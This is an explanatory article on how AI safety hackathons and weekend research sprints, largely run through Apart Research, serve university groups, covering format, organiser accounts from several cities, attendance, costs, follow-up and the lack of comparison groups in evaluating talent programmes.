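# Hackathons and research sprints as entry points for university AI safety groups

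## How a weekend research sprint works and why student groups host one

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Students at many universities run AI safety groups, which offer newcomers three main ways to get involved. A reading group meets regularly to discuss set texts, often on a drop-in basis. An introductory fellowship is a course of about six to eight weeks in which small cohorts read and discuss AI safety texts. A research sprint is an event of about 48 hours in which small teams carry out a pilot research project and submit a short report. People in the field use "research sprint" and "hackathon" interchangeably.

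"Fellowship" can mean three different things. A student group's introductory fellowship is a reading course, usually unpaid. Georgia Tech's group offered automatic places in its spring fellowship as a prize at a 2024 hackathon, according to the group's co-director, Yixiong. The Apart Fellowship is a research stage run by Apart Research, the non-profit behind many of the sprints that student groups host. Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community* explains that teams that did well in a sprint spend some months turning their project into a paper, working part-time, remotely and by default without a stipend. The third kind is a full-time paid programme. MATS, for example, offered its autumn 2026 fellows ten weeks of mentored research, $5,000 a month, housing, meals and travel.

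### From the Alignment Jams to the present

Apart began running these weekends in 2022 under the name Alignment Jams, alignment being the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The format was already close to today's. For a November weekend on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, teams of up to six people had from Friday evening to Sunday to produce a PDF report, with starter code to build on. They could work online or at hubs in London, Aarhus and Tallinn. A hub is a local site where people take part in person in a sprint that another organisation runs centrally. Apart invited local AI safety groups to host their own hubs at the next event.

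The events have grown a good deal since. In a funding request for early 2024, Apart Research aimed to double participation by bringing in 1,000 new people. By November 2025 it counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, and 485 submitted reports. Its *About* page now lists over 8,700 participants, over 50 sprints and over 1,700 projects. The totals up to November 2025 work out to about ten participants per report, and the increases since then to about three per project, so Apart has probably changed what it counts. Headcounts are imprecise in any case. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) gives 971 sign-ups but 234 entries for a single sprint in September 2026.

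Other organisations also run sprints, and some last longer. The AI Alignment Foundation's *AI Alignment Hackathon*, which has a hub in Montréal, lasts six days, from 7 to 12 December 2026. The Georgia Tech group ran a safety track within a general student hackathon on its campus.

### One sprint, step by step

Apart chooses a topic, often with a partner that has a stake in it. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), set for 11–13 December, is a joint event with the security lab Abarian. It focuses on security incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), where responders have no reliable way to tell whether a person is steering the agent. Teams pick one of three tracks: collecting traces of real agent activity, simulating agents whose controller they know, or building a method to distinguish agents steered by a person from those acting on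 their own. Entry is free. On the sign-up form, people state their experience of AI safety, from none to published work, and can sketch a project idea.

Some of the work happens before the sprint starts on Friday. Trajectory Labs strongly recommended in its *Hackathon* listing for a Toronto site that participants register at least a week ahead, in time for the brainstorming. AI Safety México, which ran hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara in June 2026, expected beginners and held introductory talks in the months before.

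The weekend opens with talks, and hubs often use those provided by the central organisers. For example, the host of the Santa Cruz, Bolivia, site for Apart Research's *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon* planned to stream the keynotes and mentoring sessions into a shared workspace. Participants at Georgia Tech complained that workshops held during the event cut into their working time, and Yixiong advises holding workshops before the hacking begins.

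People who came without a team then find one, and the 48 hours start. Each team looks through the starter materials, picks a question small enough for a weekend, runs an experiment, usually drops it for another, and writes up the results that hold up. Participants at the 2022 events worked an average of 16 or 17 hours. Hosts can set milestones, such as a short proposal to the room on the first evening and a progress report halfway through. The Mexican hubs added a three-hour rehearsal on the first day. Many participants turned out to be expecting to build a product, and the mentors still had time to steer them towards a research question.

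By the Sunday deadline, each team uploads a PDF report with a short summary. Code, slides and a recorded presentation are optional. Apart advised Schipper, who judged eight of the September entries, to spend twenty to thirty minutes on each, including written feedback, and Schipper thought that was about right. Schipper had trouble keeping the same standard from the first report to the last, and a script Schipper wrote to check this showed that the standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. That is one judge and eight reports, but it is a good reason not to read much into small differences in rank.

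A hub may add its own contest. At Apart Research's November *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), the plan for the Los Angeles site included short presentations, an audience vote and a local prize pool of $4,000, as large as the global one. Projects there also entered the global round automatically.

Most teams stop after receiving feedback, but a few continue to further stages. In November 2025, Apart Research described its program as three stages: a 48-hour Sprint, a Studio lasting four to six weeks and a Fellowship lasting four to six months. The Studio is largely self-directed. *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, Apart Research's guide for new entrants, allots about two weeks to polishing the weekend's report for sharing and about four more to writing an optional research proposal. Fellowship teams commit at least ten hours a week and get a project manager, computing credits and help towards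 a peer-reviewed publication.

The hackathon project serves as the application. Apart Research says it usually invites the top 5 to 20 per cent of projects to the Studio, and that about 40 per cent of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship. If teams stay together, 2 to 8 per cent of projects reach the Fellowship. Apart may since have dropped the Studio as a separate step, because its website no longer lists it among its programmes and its November and December 2026 events offer selected teams a place in the Fellowship directly. Apart also took ordinary applications for a 2026 fellowship on secure program synthesis, run with Atlas Computing, so a sprint is not the only way in.

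### Who supplies what

Apart Research handles what a student group would find hardest to arrange. It recruits speakers, online mentors and judges, secures prize money, often from sponsors, and runs the platform for sign-ups and submissions. In 2025 it put the cost of launching one more hackathon for 300 or more participants at about $12,500, with partners giving each team another $400 in computing credits.

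The local group finds a room, feeds people, publicises the event on campus and keeps the participants company. (The Toronto site offered coffee and tea and left meals to nearby restaurants.) Company matters a great deal to beginners, who rarely post questions in an online chat full of strangers. A host who goes round the tables twice a day can hear those questions, answer the easy ones and help a team put the hard ones to a mentor. None of this takes research expertise, which is a large part of the appeal for a new group.

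The amount of work a host takes on varies widely. AI Safety México recruited its own speakers, mentors and judges, got free venues from universities and a state innovation centre, and worked out four shared tracks with the organisers of other Latin American hubs. The Georgia Tech group ran a track inside somebody else's hackathon, so it had to write the track, arrange the prizes and compete with every other track for attention. Yixiong's impression was that the main organisers found the group a chore to deal with. He named becoming a regular Apart site as a possible next step.

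### Kran's design advice

Esben Kran, a former chief executive of Apart who now sits on its board, wrote a long reply to Yixiong's account. His reply is the most explicit explanation of why sprints have this format.

Kran says a sprint should last at least two days. Apart wants original pilot studies that can stand on their own, and its few one-day events didn't work very well except for brainstorming. Teams often have no working code or settled idea on Sunday morning, then go on to win the top prize. Kran credits the hours they spent trying and discarding ideas, and most teams would still be doing that when a one-day event ended.

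Kran also advises against running a sprint past the weekend, because people with jobs or classes on Monday tend to stay away if they think rivals will use the weekdays to win the main prize. In Apart's experience, Kran says, people predictably spend less time on a project when they have three weeks than when they have only a weekend, though prizes may change this. Kran gives no figures. The six-day Montréal event is longer than Kran advises.

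Kran says starter code should let a participant produce something worth submitting by copying the code and typing two commands, or by stepping through a ready-made notebook. He says Apart rarely, if ever, sees teams submit the template unchanged, because people who start with working code need only small changes to make a project of their own.

The report template deserves the same effort. Participants will spend most of the weekend working in it, so it should contain everything they need to know about what to submit. Kran would also publish the template, the resources and a list of ideas early, so that participants don't have to spend Saturday working out the task.

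Apart has tried several ways of matching people who arrive alone, and Kran reports that matching by research idea works better than matching by background. The best system so far has people brainstorm before the event, share their ideas online and form teams around the ones they like. When most participants are beginners, though, a team formed this way may still have one person who knows the field and two who are lost and may not say so. An organiser who hosted early sprints for a new group in Budapest dealt with this by asking on the sign-up form what sort of team people wanted, so that newcomers could ask to work with other newcomers.

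Last come the judging criteria, which participants use to decide what to work on. They therefore shape the projects well before any judge opens a report. Apart usually applies some version of three:

- **Topic:** does the project advance the subject of the sprint? For a hackathon on agent security, that meant knowing more than before about how to detect dangerous agents, guard against them or build safer ones.
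- **Safety:** would the project, fully carried out, make a world with superintelligent AI even marginally safer?
- **Method:** is the work well executed, is the code open to inspection, and are the results likely to hold beyond the cases tested?

All of this advice comes from practitioners' experience. Kran had watched a great many sprints but had not compared two versions of the same one. Yixiong found the advice consistent with the Georgia Tech experience and said that starter materials and clear submission requirements matter most on a campus. This agreement is useful, but it comes from a group that Apart had just helped. Kran disclosed that an Apart researcher had given a workshop at Georgia Tech.

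### Outreach or selection

A student group and Apart can want different things from the same weekend. The Budapest organiser wanted to reach students who had never encountered AI safety. For that purpose, a sprint is valuable if it gets a few people excited enough to go deeper afterwards, and it hardly matters if their first project is naive. A weekend is also easier to agree to than an eight-week course, both for a curious student and for another society that might co-host. But most of the work is then following up. The organiser warned against assuming that people who enjoyed the weekend would sign up for the group's course, and recommended an email within a day or two, an introductory book for those who took the event seriously, and a place on the mailing list.

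Apart Research runs its sprints to find talent. It describes its programme as a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit" and regards letting people go after a Sprint or Studio as a feature, because it would rather concentrate support on the most promising projects than bring everyone through. Undergraduates are welcome, but Apart mainly seeks experienced people from science and engineering. By its own figures, participants in its fellowship programmes have a median of 4.3 years of professional experience, and only 26 per cent are students.

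Outreach and selection call for different measures of success. If thirty first-year students come to a hub and submit weak reports, but five of them join the reading group the following week, the weekend has gone very well for the student group but produced no candidates for Apart. If three working engineers use the same room, win a prize, enter the Fellowship and never visit the campus again, Apart has found the people it wanted, but the group has gained no members. An organiser interested in selection will therefore count strong reports and the teams that advance. One interested in outreach will track conversion, the share of people at one stage who go on to a later one, and especially how many newcomers become engaged members, who keep taking part in the group after their first programme.

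The choice also affects the planning. Yixiong argues that a track inside a general hackathon reaches people who would never answer an advertisement for an AI safety event, which helps only if the host wants new audiences. Prizes can serve either goal. Cash rewards the best report, while a guaranteed place in the group's own reading course gives the winners a reason to come back. Georgia Tech offered both. One event can also partly serve both goals, as in Mexico, where the hubs aimed at beginners and still sent a project on to the Apart Fellowship. But a host interested in outreach has to keep its own records of who returns, because prize lists leave out people whose projects won nothing, and Apart Research acknowledges that it used to track only limited data on participants at local sites.

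## What organisers report from their own events

The fullest records of local sprints are the accounts that hosts publish afterwards, several of which were written by student groups. Yixiong covered the safety track at Georgia Tech in 2024. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* (Lucy and Josh) describes two attempts at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2024–25, the group's first year. *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective* (Covarrubias, Solar and Weibel, 2023) reports on a "Thinkathon" that launched a student group at UC Chile in Santiago. 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety* lists the projects from a Paris site that a student association at the coding school 42 hosted in March 2025.

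Other hosts were local or national groups. The Budapest group hosted two sprints, and in June 2026 two national groups ran sites for Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes the Colombian site. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes the two Mexican sites, where most participants came from two partner universities. *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology* covers a hackathon for students in Ribeirão Preto, Brazil.

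| Event | Host | Signed up | Came | Stayed or submitted | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, February 2023 | Student group, with two student councils | – | 40, plus 10 online | – | 13 |
| Budapest, first sprint | Local group recruiting students | about 13 | about 10 | about 7 | – |
| Budapest, second sprint | Local group recruiting students | about 45 | about half | fewer | – |
| Ribeirão Preto, December 2023 | Organisers within a university | – | 30 | – | 3 "noteworthy" |
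| Georgia Tech, 2024 | Student group, inside a general hackathon | – | about 350 (whole event) | about 50 (safety track) | 16, of which 6 relevant |
| UBC, optional project period | Student group | a few interested | – | 0 | 0 |
| UBC, one-day sprint | Student group | – | 2 | – | – |
| Paris, March 2025 | Student association | – | – | 15 named authors | 5 |
| Bogotá, June 2026 | National group | 179 | 33 | 25 | 11 |
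| Mérida and Guadalajara, June 2026 | National group, with two universities | 106 | 65 (3 online) | – | 19 |

Many entries in the table are dashes, which mean that the organisers gave no figure. Without the number of sign-ups or arrivals, nobody can work out how many people dropped out. Organisers also tend to write soon after the event. Gelves published after a month, Montalvo and colleagues after seven weeks, and Covarrubias and colleagues after ten weeks, which is too early to know whether anyone stayed involved.

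Hosts have little reason to write up a weekend that failed. The two UBC attempts are on record because Lucy and Josh included a paragraph about them in a review of their group's whole year. The June 2026 hackathon had 17 hubs, and the most detailed account comes from the hub with the best results. So sprints probably fail more often than the table suggests.

### How many come and how many finish

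Hosts can expect between a third and a half of the people who plan to come not to turn up. In Mexico, 65 of 106 people came. In Bogotá, Gelves accepted about 60 applicants for roughly 40 places, and 33 arrived on the Friday. Only three of the 13 people who signed up for Budapest's first sprint didn't come, so the organiser was surprised when half the applicants to the second one didn't.

Gelves advises other hosts to accept about 50 per cent more people than they have room for. That would mean 60 acceptances for 40 places, but at Bogotá's no-show rate a host would need about 73. Other hosts may have fewer no-shows, because the Sunday of the Bogotá event was a national election day, which kept at least one strong applicant away. The Budapest organiser found that many people who confirmed early still didn't come, and now recommends sending a reminder on Wednesday, with a Thursday deadline to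 confirm, for an event that starts on Friday.

Some of the people who turn up leave before the weekend ends. In Budapest, seven of the ten stayed for most of it. In Bogotá, 24 were still working on Sunday, about 15 presented that evening and 12 stayed until five in the morning to finish. Gelves had prepaid food for 40 people through to Sunday. Allowing for both no-shows and people who leave early, a group that wants 20 people to finish needs roughly 40 to 50 sign-ups, or that many acceptances if it selects participants.

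Direct invitations filled the Bogotá hub. Gelves used AI agents to find the WhatsApp groups of Colombia's tech communities, draft a message for each, and email about 50 professors. LinkedIn advertising cost about $180 and brought in one application. At UBC, department newsletters worked far better than any other channel for promoting the group's programmes.

### Getting projects that are about safety

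Georgia Tech's group got few relevant projects from its safety track at a general hackathon, even though the event drew about 350 people and 104 projects. Sixteen teams entered the track, which asked for ways to test AI models for dangerous or otherwise interesting capabilities, and Yixiong judged six of the entries solid. One of the six measured how often a model still refuses requests after its internal activity is changed to steer it away from refusing. Another put AI agents into games such as the prisoner's dilemma and observed what they did.

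Much of the noise came from the rules, which let teams submit to as many tracks as they liked. A team could add the safety track to a project built for another prize without giving anything up. But a team that took the safety track seriously usually ended up with a project that suited no other track, so it lost its chance at those prizes. Students also wanted to use the tools they already knew, and many thought they had no advantage in an unfamiliar subject.

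The group was also hard to find in the building. It held office hours and projected remote speakers onto a screen, but it had no table at check-in, the only time everybody is there. Most teams settle on an idea and a track by the end of the first day. Yixiong guesses that a proper physical presence would have doubled the number of solid projects. Yixiong also says the main organisers never really tried to understand the track, but concedes that both sides were probably at fault.

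Yixiong still considered the track a success. The people who ran it roughly estimated that 100 people had some contact with the safety material and 20 engaged with it more deeply. Most of the solid projects came from people new to the field.

The group later became slightly less enthusiastic about hackathons. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv still considered the track worthwhile, partly because a good share of those who submitted later got involved with the group. But they found that hackathons take a lot of effort, and said they would rather run them for specialised audiences, such as PhD students in machine learning. A year later, the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* listed no hackathon among the group's activities.

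Teams in Chile had the opposite problem, since their topics were clearly about safety but far too hard. Two of the six challenges on offer were open research problems from a prize competition: how to stop a system from learning a goal that only looks right during training, and how to build one that lets people switch it off. About three-quarters of the teams picked one of these, whatever their experience, and quickly got stuck. The first and third prizes went to teams that had chosen a smaller question about honesty in language models and run experiments on it. Covarrubias and colleagues concluded that they should have made the difficulty clearer and told beginners to aim for a small step instead of a solution.

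In Mexico, the first-day rehearsal identified the people who had come to build a product. Gelves tried to address this before the weekend by asking every applicant which problem they would work on and how they would start. Gelves says the answers predict the quality of a submission better than credentials do, but gives no scores to support this. The question is still easy to add, and it makes people think about a project before Friday. All these experiences fit Kran's advice to publish ideas, starter code and a report template early.

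### The calendar and the mentors

UBC's group received 58 applications for its introductory programme in the first term. But when the organisers offered participants an optional project during reading break, a few said they were interested and nobody did one. The organisers' second attempt, a one-day sprint without mentors in the week before final exams, drew two people.

Lucy and Josh blame the dates and the missing mentors. They also think they should have made the project a compulsory part of the programme and said so at the start, instead of asking busy students for extra time halfway through. Their successors plan to include a project in each programme, such as a blog post or a replication of a paper, with ready-made ideas and clear criteria for success. Lucy and Josh's explanation is plausible, but so much went wrong at once that nobody can tell which problem mattered most. The one-day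 sprint was also shorter than anything Kran recommends.

Georgia Tech's group had similar trouble with projects that competed with coursework. In 2025–26, people who had finished its introductory fellowship did research sprints of one to two weeks. The group offered to help them find outside mentors, but none went on to pursue a project independently. The organisers also mentored six projects themselves and expect two to produce something publishable. Both participants and organisers said they lacked the time.

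The Chilean event took place in the summer holidays, and 40 people came at nine in the morning to venues that several of them found too far away. Just over half were about to start their first year. But the university couldn't host the event because of its academic calendar, so the organisers had to find two other venues within days. The Bogotá hub's event clashed with the election, and people arrived late and left early. A host should check exams, public holidays and elections before agreeing to a date. The central organiser sets the date of an Apart sprint, so a host with a clash may have to wait for the next one.

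Remote mentors can at least partly make up for a lack of local experts. The Chilean group knew few local people with AI safety experience, so it brought in mentors online, and participants rated their help 4.4 out of 5. In Bogotá, the strongest technical mentors were also online, while the governance experts were on site, and technical teams asked for more in-person help. Montalvo and colleagues credit mentors who were available all weekend with keeping teams working on their research questions when they might have settled for a demo. None of these hosts ran a comparable weekend without mentors, so the only evidence is that participants valued the help and that the one sprint known to have had no mentors went badly.

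The Bogotá hub had no list of who was coming or what they wanted to build, which made Friday's team formation confusing. One strong participant dropped out partly because there was no easy way to find good teammates. The internet connection was unreliable and the hub had no computing credits, so participants used their own mobile data and paid for their own computing.

### Prizes and surveys

The Bogotá hub won four of the 13 prizes and honourable mentions in the Global South hackathon, which drew 216 entries. One winning team compiled a dataset of attacks that Colombian armed groups carried out with modified commercial drones. Another winner, working alone, studied which steps in a model's reasoning fix a social bias in its answer. Apart had reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, so these two projects won against entries from their own region.

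Gelves stresses that newcomers did this work, and most of those who submitted had never done AI safety research. But the hub chose its participants from 179 applicants and favoured those who had already engaged with the field. That selection may have contributed as much to the hub's success as anything that happened in the house. Gelves also lists results for all 17 hub cities. Outside Bogotá, teams placed 24 of their 118 projects in the top fifth, almost exactly what chance would give, so having a hub nearby did not raise a project's rank on average.

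The Mexican hubs are closer to what a student group could expect from an open event. Nobody there had research experience in AI safety. One of the 19 projects reached the top fifth and four reached the top half, where chance alone would have put nine or ten. Montalvo and colleagues conclude that prior experience mattered less than they had expected, but their own rankings suggest that it mattered quite a lot. The project that Apart picked for its Fellowship is the main evidence on their side. (Gelves's list has only 14 projects for the two Mexican cities. Teams reported their own locations, which may explain some of the difference.)

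Participants who answered surveys were very happy. In Bogotá, 16 people completed Apart's questionnaire and gave an average of 9.3 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the event. Fifteen said they had become significantly more interested in AI safety, and 14 said they were now trying to move into the field. Nine were continuing their project or starting related work. Gelves rightly advises caution about the career figure. Only about half of the 33 people who arrived answered, and those who left on Saturday are unlikely to have done so. If none of the others was trying to move into the field, the share would fall from 88 to 42 per cent. People who have just spent a weekend working on something with new friends may also feel differently a month later.

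The Chilean survey has the same weakness. About three-quarters of its 26 respondents had not heard of AI safety before the event, so the Thinkathon reached new people. Respondents' interest in working on the subject rose moderately, but the organisers measured this by asking them afterwards to recall their earlier interest. The complaints may be more useful to a host than the praise. Respondents complained of too little food on the second day, too few chances to meet other participants, and distant venues.

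### What a weekend costs

The Bogotá hub spent about $3,430, or $104 per participant and about $310 per report. Nearly half went on seven catered meals and snacks. The rest went on a rented house, furniture and equipment, travel for people from other cities, AI tools and advertising. Apart paid about $3,030 of the total.

Mexico's two hubs cost about $35 a head, or about $120 a report. Free venues account for part of the difference from Bogotá, but food alone cost $48 a head there. The Chilean event also cost about $35 a head, with $20 for food and $15 for prizes. The student councils provided most of the prize money. A student group that can get free rooms and cook or order cheaply should be able to stay near $35 a head. It helps to ask early who pays, because Apart's arrangements have changed. Apart once allowed the Budapest group $75 a person, then for a time told hosts to apply for their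 own funding.

These figures cover only the cost of adding a local site to an event that someone else has already paid for. Apart Research's figure of about $12,500 for a 300-person sprint adds roughly $42 per participant, which would bring the total per participant to about $146 in Bogotá and $77 in Mexico. Prizes may be extra. *AI Safety & Cybersecurity*, the listing for a warm-up event, gave the central prize money as $6,000. The later stages cost far more per person. Apart estimates $1,000 to support one participant in the Studio and $5,000 for one in the Fellowship, so one Fellowship place costs more than the whole weekend in Bogotá.

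The largest omission is organisers' time. Gelves prepared the hub without pay, over six weeks of evenings and weekends around a full-time job. The Mexican team took three months and filled 42 roles (organisers, speakers, judges, mentors and volunteers) for 65 participants. Neither host recorded hours. If the six Mexican organisers had each worked just two hours a week for twelve weeks, their time at $15 an hour would have been worth about $2,200, nearly as much as the hubs' total spending.

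Gelves says the Bogotá group is limited more by organiser time than by money or talent. Gelves also ran the hub largely alone, which left it vulnerable when Gelves became exhausted and handed the opening session to a volunteer without checking the material. The talks went badly, and Gelves suspects that this lowered attendance for the rest of the weekend.

### After the weekend

The Chilean organisers held their Thinkathon to fill an introductory course, and many participants were eager to apply. But the course was badly delayed, and applications had only just opened when the organisers wrote their account ten weeks after the event. They regretted not talking more about the group during the event and not following up sooner. They also ended the in-person part without a proper closing session, which left some teams lost during the two remote days that followed.

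The same group, AI Safety @ UC Chile, later ran a much shorter contest with the next steps already in place, and reported 58 sign-ups. Three of those people applied to the group's upcoming introductory fellowship and all three got in, though the organisers were unsure whether two of them would have applied anyway. Eight attendees also signed up for an Apart sprint, and five of them submitted a project together. The organisers were confident that this would not have happened without the contest. These numbers are small, but they count actual steps, which are better evidence than a statement of interest on a form. The group did no exit survey, which it called a mistake, and the organiser in Budapest forgot the feedback form twice.

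Follow-up in Bogotá was more active. Within a month Gelves had held a picnic and one-to-one conversations, posted entry-level opportunities in the group's chat every day, and encouraged people to take courses and attend conferences. One of the speakers was discussing a research group with the organisers. Gelves found that participants wanted to keep working, but that a part-time volunteer could not keep up with them.

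Most student groups also depend on volunteers. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a 2024 guide to the opinions of organisers from 13 student groups, reports strong agreement that it is better to run a few programmes well than many with little support. Organisers who only have time to run the weekend event would do better to invite fewer people and keep some evenings free to meet them again.

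## What surveys and programme records show about participants afterwards

Organisers who keep meeting participants after a sprint can see who comes back. Finding out whether the sprint changed anyone's career plans is harder, and few organisers have asked participants the same question about their plans before and after an event.

Apart's first hackathon, in 2022, ran for 44 hours online and at one physical site. Fifteen participants submitted seven projects on the behaviour of language models. The organisers reported that participants' probability of working in alignment rose by an average of 12.5%, but did not say whether this was a relative increase or one in percentage points. A participant who began at 20% would end at 22.5% on the first reading and 32.5% on the second. The organisers also did not report the starting level or the number of answers. Later figures don't settle the matter,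 because Apart's more recent records count papers and jobs, and the Bogotá participants judged the change in their interest only after the event.

At UBC, Lucy and Josh asked people in the group's introductory course how much they agreed with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." On a five-point scale, the mean was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered in the first session and 3.69 among the 16 who answered in the seventh and last session. The median was 3.5 both times. The figures cover only the first term because Josh forgot to repeat the survey in the second.

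The six missing people could account for the whole rise. If all 16 people who answered the second time had also answered the first time, and none had changed their mind, the six who left would have averaged about 2.7, slightly below the midpoint. That is plausible, since people with lukewarm intentions seem the most likely to leave a course. Participants answered anonymously, so nobody can match the two sets of answers to check.

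The two results are not directly comparable. UBC's mean rose by 0.28 out of a possible four points, or 7 per cent of the range, but this measures a change in agreement, while the 12.5 per cent figure is about probability. The questions also differed, since a career in alignment is narrower than a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Both groups were very small as well. The surveys therefore give no reason to prefer a weekend over a course, or vice versa.

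Research on other hackathons gives little reason to expect a big change in participants. *Can participation in a hackathon impact the motivation of software engineering students?* (2024) surveyed students before and after an event and found no statistically significant change in motivation. The researchers point out that their sample was small and that students who volunteer may arrive highly motivated, leaving little room for a rise. *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (2022), a review of the field, reports that teams often abandon projects they had meant to continue. Researchers have hardly studied whether hackathons bring people into a lasting community, which is what a student group would most like to know.

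The survey was evidence against Josh's hope that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to change many students' plans. Josh had hoped so because students often give so little thought to their careers. About seven of the roughly 50 people who took part in the group's programmes in its first year now work in AI safety, and Josh guesses that the group helped cause at least some of those career choices. Josh suspects that paid jobs in the field look out of reach, and that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments. If so, a survey on the last day of any short programme will miss most of its effect.

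### Apart's participants, fellows and placements

Programme records count what people did, which is better evidence than what they intended. Apart has published totals at several points.

| | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 42 | 45 | 50+ |
| Participants | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Reports or projects | – | 485 | 1,700+ |
| People in the Studio since December 2024 | 40 | 45 | – |
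| Fellows | 105 | 105 | 100+ |
| Placements | 26 | 30 | – |

Apart Research gave the mid-2025 figures in an appeal for funding to continue past June. The November figures also come from an appeal, in which it counted placements at more than 20 organisations. Its newest totals do not include placements.

The 0.6 per cent obtained by dividing 30 placements by 5,000 participants is not the chance that a sprint leads to a job. The 5,000 probably include more than 1,000 people who were taking part in a sprint on the weekend Apart published the total, and none of them had had time to find a job through it. The same calculation for mid-2025 gives 0.7 per cent, so the apparent rate fell while the number of placements rose.

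People also reached these jobs by different routes. Apart had only the Fellowship in 2023 and added the Studio in late 2024. It does not say how many of the 30 were fellows. If all of them were, the rate among fellows would be 29 per cent, nearly fifty times as high. The count also omits most people at local sites, because Apart hardly tracked them. Organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere have told Apart of several career changes that it expects to add.

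A few named people have moved from hackathons into AI safety careers. According to Apart Research, Sami Jawhar joined METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, largely because of a hackathon project. He seems to be the METR hire Apart had described earlier, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who took part in a sprint that Apart ran with METR in March 2024. Cameron Tice, who founded the safety organisation Geodesic Research, said his life changed the moment he applied for an Apart hackathon. Philip Quirke worked in IT with no experience of AI before joining Apart's programmes, and went on to lead safety research at the company Martian. Apart chose these people as its best cases, so they cannot show how often a sprint leads to a career. At least two of them also seem to have had earlier careers, which makes them a poor guide to what happens to undergraduates.

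Apart Research says it deliberately takes only a few people further after a sprint, and that those who leave still gain research experience and a report they can show to others. But in the same appeal it said it had about four full-time staff, was working at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants. Some people therefore leave because Apart lacks the money or staff time to support them, even if their work is good.

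For a student group that wants members, the people to reach are the participants Apart doesn't invite to continue. Beginners among them may conclude that AI safety isn't for them, although nobody has measured how often this happens. The host can make this less likely by explaining on the first evening that most teams go no further with Apart, and by giving the date of the group's next meeting. The group can't predict attendance at that meeting from Apart's placements.

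### Judging ability when AI does some of the work

Apart selects people by what they produce in a weekend, and AI tools make that work harder to interpret. For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed participants from different teams at a two-day hackathon in central Europe. The participants used AI to write code, learn unfamiliar topics, brainstorm and prepare documentation. All of them tried to check the output before using it, though no team had a rule about this. Time pressure and limited knowledge of the subject restricted how well they could check it, and beginners at a safety sprint face both problems.

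*Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) examines a hackathon for vibe coding, in which people describe software in plain language and AI writes it. The researchers think such events could attract people who would otherwise stay away because they believe they lack the technical skill. That would help a group with outreach but make selection harder, because a working prototype no longer shows that its makers could have written the code or would notice a mistake in it.

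Schipper warns that a well-presented report can also mislead a judge by making its method seem sounder than it is, and so counted each question about a report towards only one score. For method, Schipper asked whether an outsider could check the central claim, whether the team admitted what its work did not show, and whether it had read the primary sources. On Schipper's first pass, the eight reports averaged 2.9 out of 5 for presentation and 2.4 for method, and only two withstood scrutiny.

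The questions remain useful when AI may have written the prose, although Schipper was not studying the use of AI. A local host can also ask a team in person why it dropped an experiment or what result would have changed its mind. People who understand their project should be able to answer. It is unclear whether a strong weekend project still predicts good research later.

### The missing comparison group

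In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes, including Apart's, and found that none had published any comparison group. The auditor used AI to find the programmes' claims and checked each figure against the live page. Two programmes gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave its full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began. The programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect (the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the programme) had only asked the participants about it.

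The audit covers only what programmes have published. A MATS staff member replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had done several detailed investigations of MATS but had not released them. Outsiders can't learn from these investigations, though they may be good.

Measuring a programme's effect requires a comparison group, because people who choose or are selected for a programme would often have done well without it. Thirty per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and the auditor argues that people this keen are the most likely to have entered the field on their own. Lucy and Josh give an example from UBC. Lucy met someone at a dance class who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later got into MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. The UBC group, MATS and Anthropic could all list him as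 a success, but he might have ended up in the same place without at least one of them.

Apart Research's process filters participants several times. Its *Blogpost Studio Application* required invited teams to first turn their report into a blog post, and each member who wanted a place had to fill in a form. Anyone who reached the Studio that way had given up a weekend and then volunteered for more work. Such people would probably have gone further than the average participant even if the Studio had taught them nothing.

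The auditor proposes a regression discontinuity design, which would compare applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed. Many programmes score applications and accept people above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it should differ little, so any gap between their later careers is probably due to the programme. The auditor would use LinkedIn and other public records, rather than a survey, to find out who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Programmes would need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to reuse their scores.

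Suppose 12 of 30 people who narrowly got in are working in the field by then, compared with 9 of 30 who narrowly missed. The programme could advertise a success rate of 40 per cent, but its estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. With so few people, the margin of error would be about 24 points either way. The auditor therefore wants several programmes to pool their data.

The MATS staff member objected that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, so it can be useful even to those who would have entered it eventually. The auditor answered that the same design could compare how long people take to find their first job. The MATS staff member also opposed another reader's suggestion to admit some fellows by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and choose whom they work with. That is a fair point against a lottery, but the auditor's design uses decisions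 that programmes have already made.

Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, a training programme the audit did not cover, raised a more serious problem. The best three people in a group of 15 may matter more than the other 12 combined, but a comparison of applicants near the cut-off leaves them out. The auditor, replying to another reader who made a similar point, said that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed on their own, so a programme may make the most difference to marginal ones. Both claims are guesses. The auditor concedes that the design is better suited to helping a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places than to deciding whether the programme should exist. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

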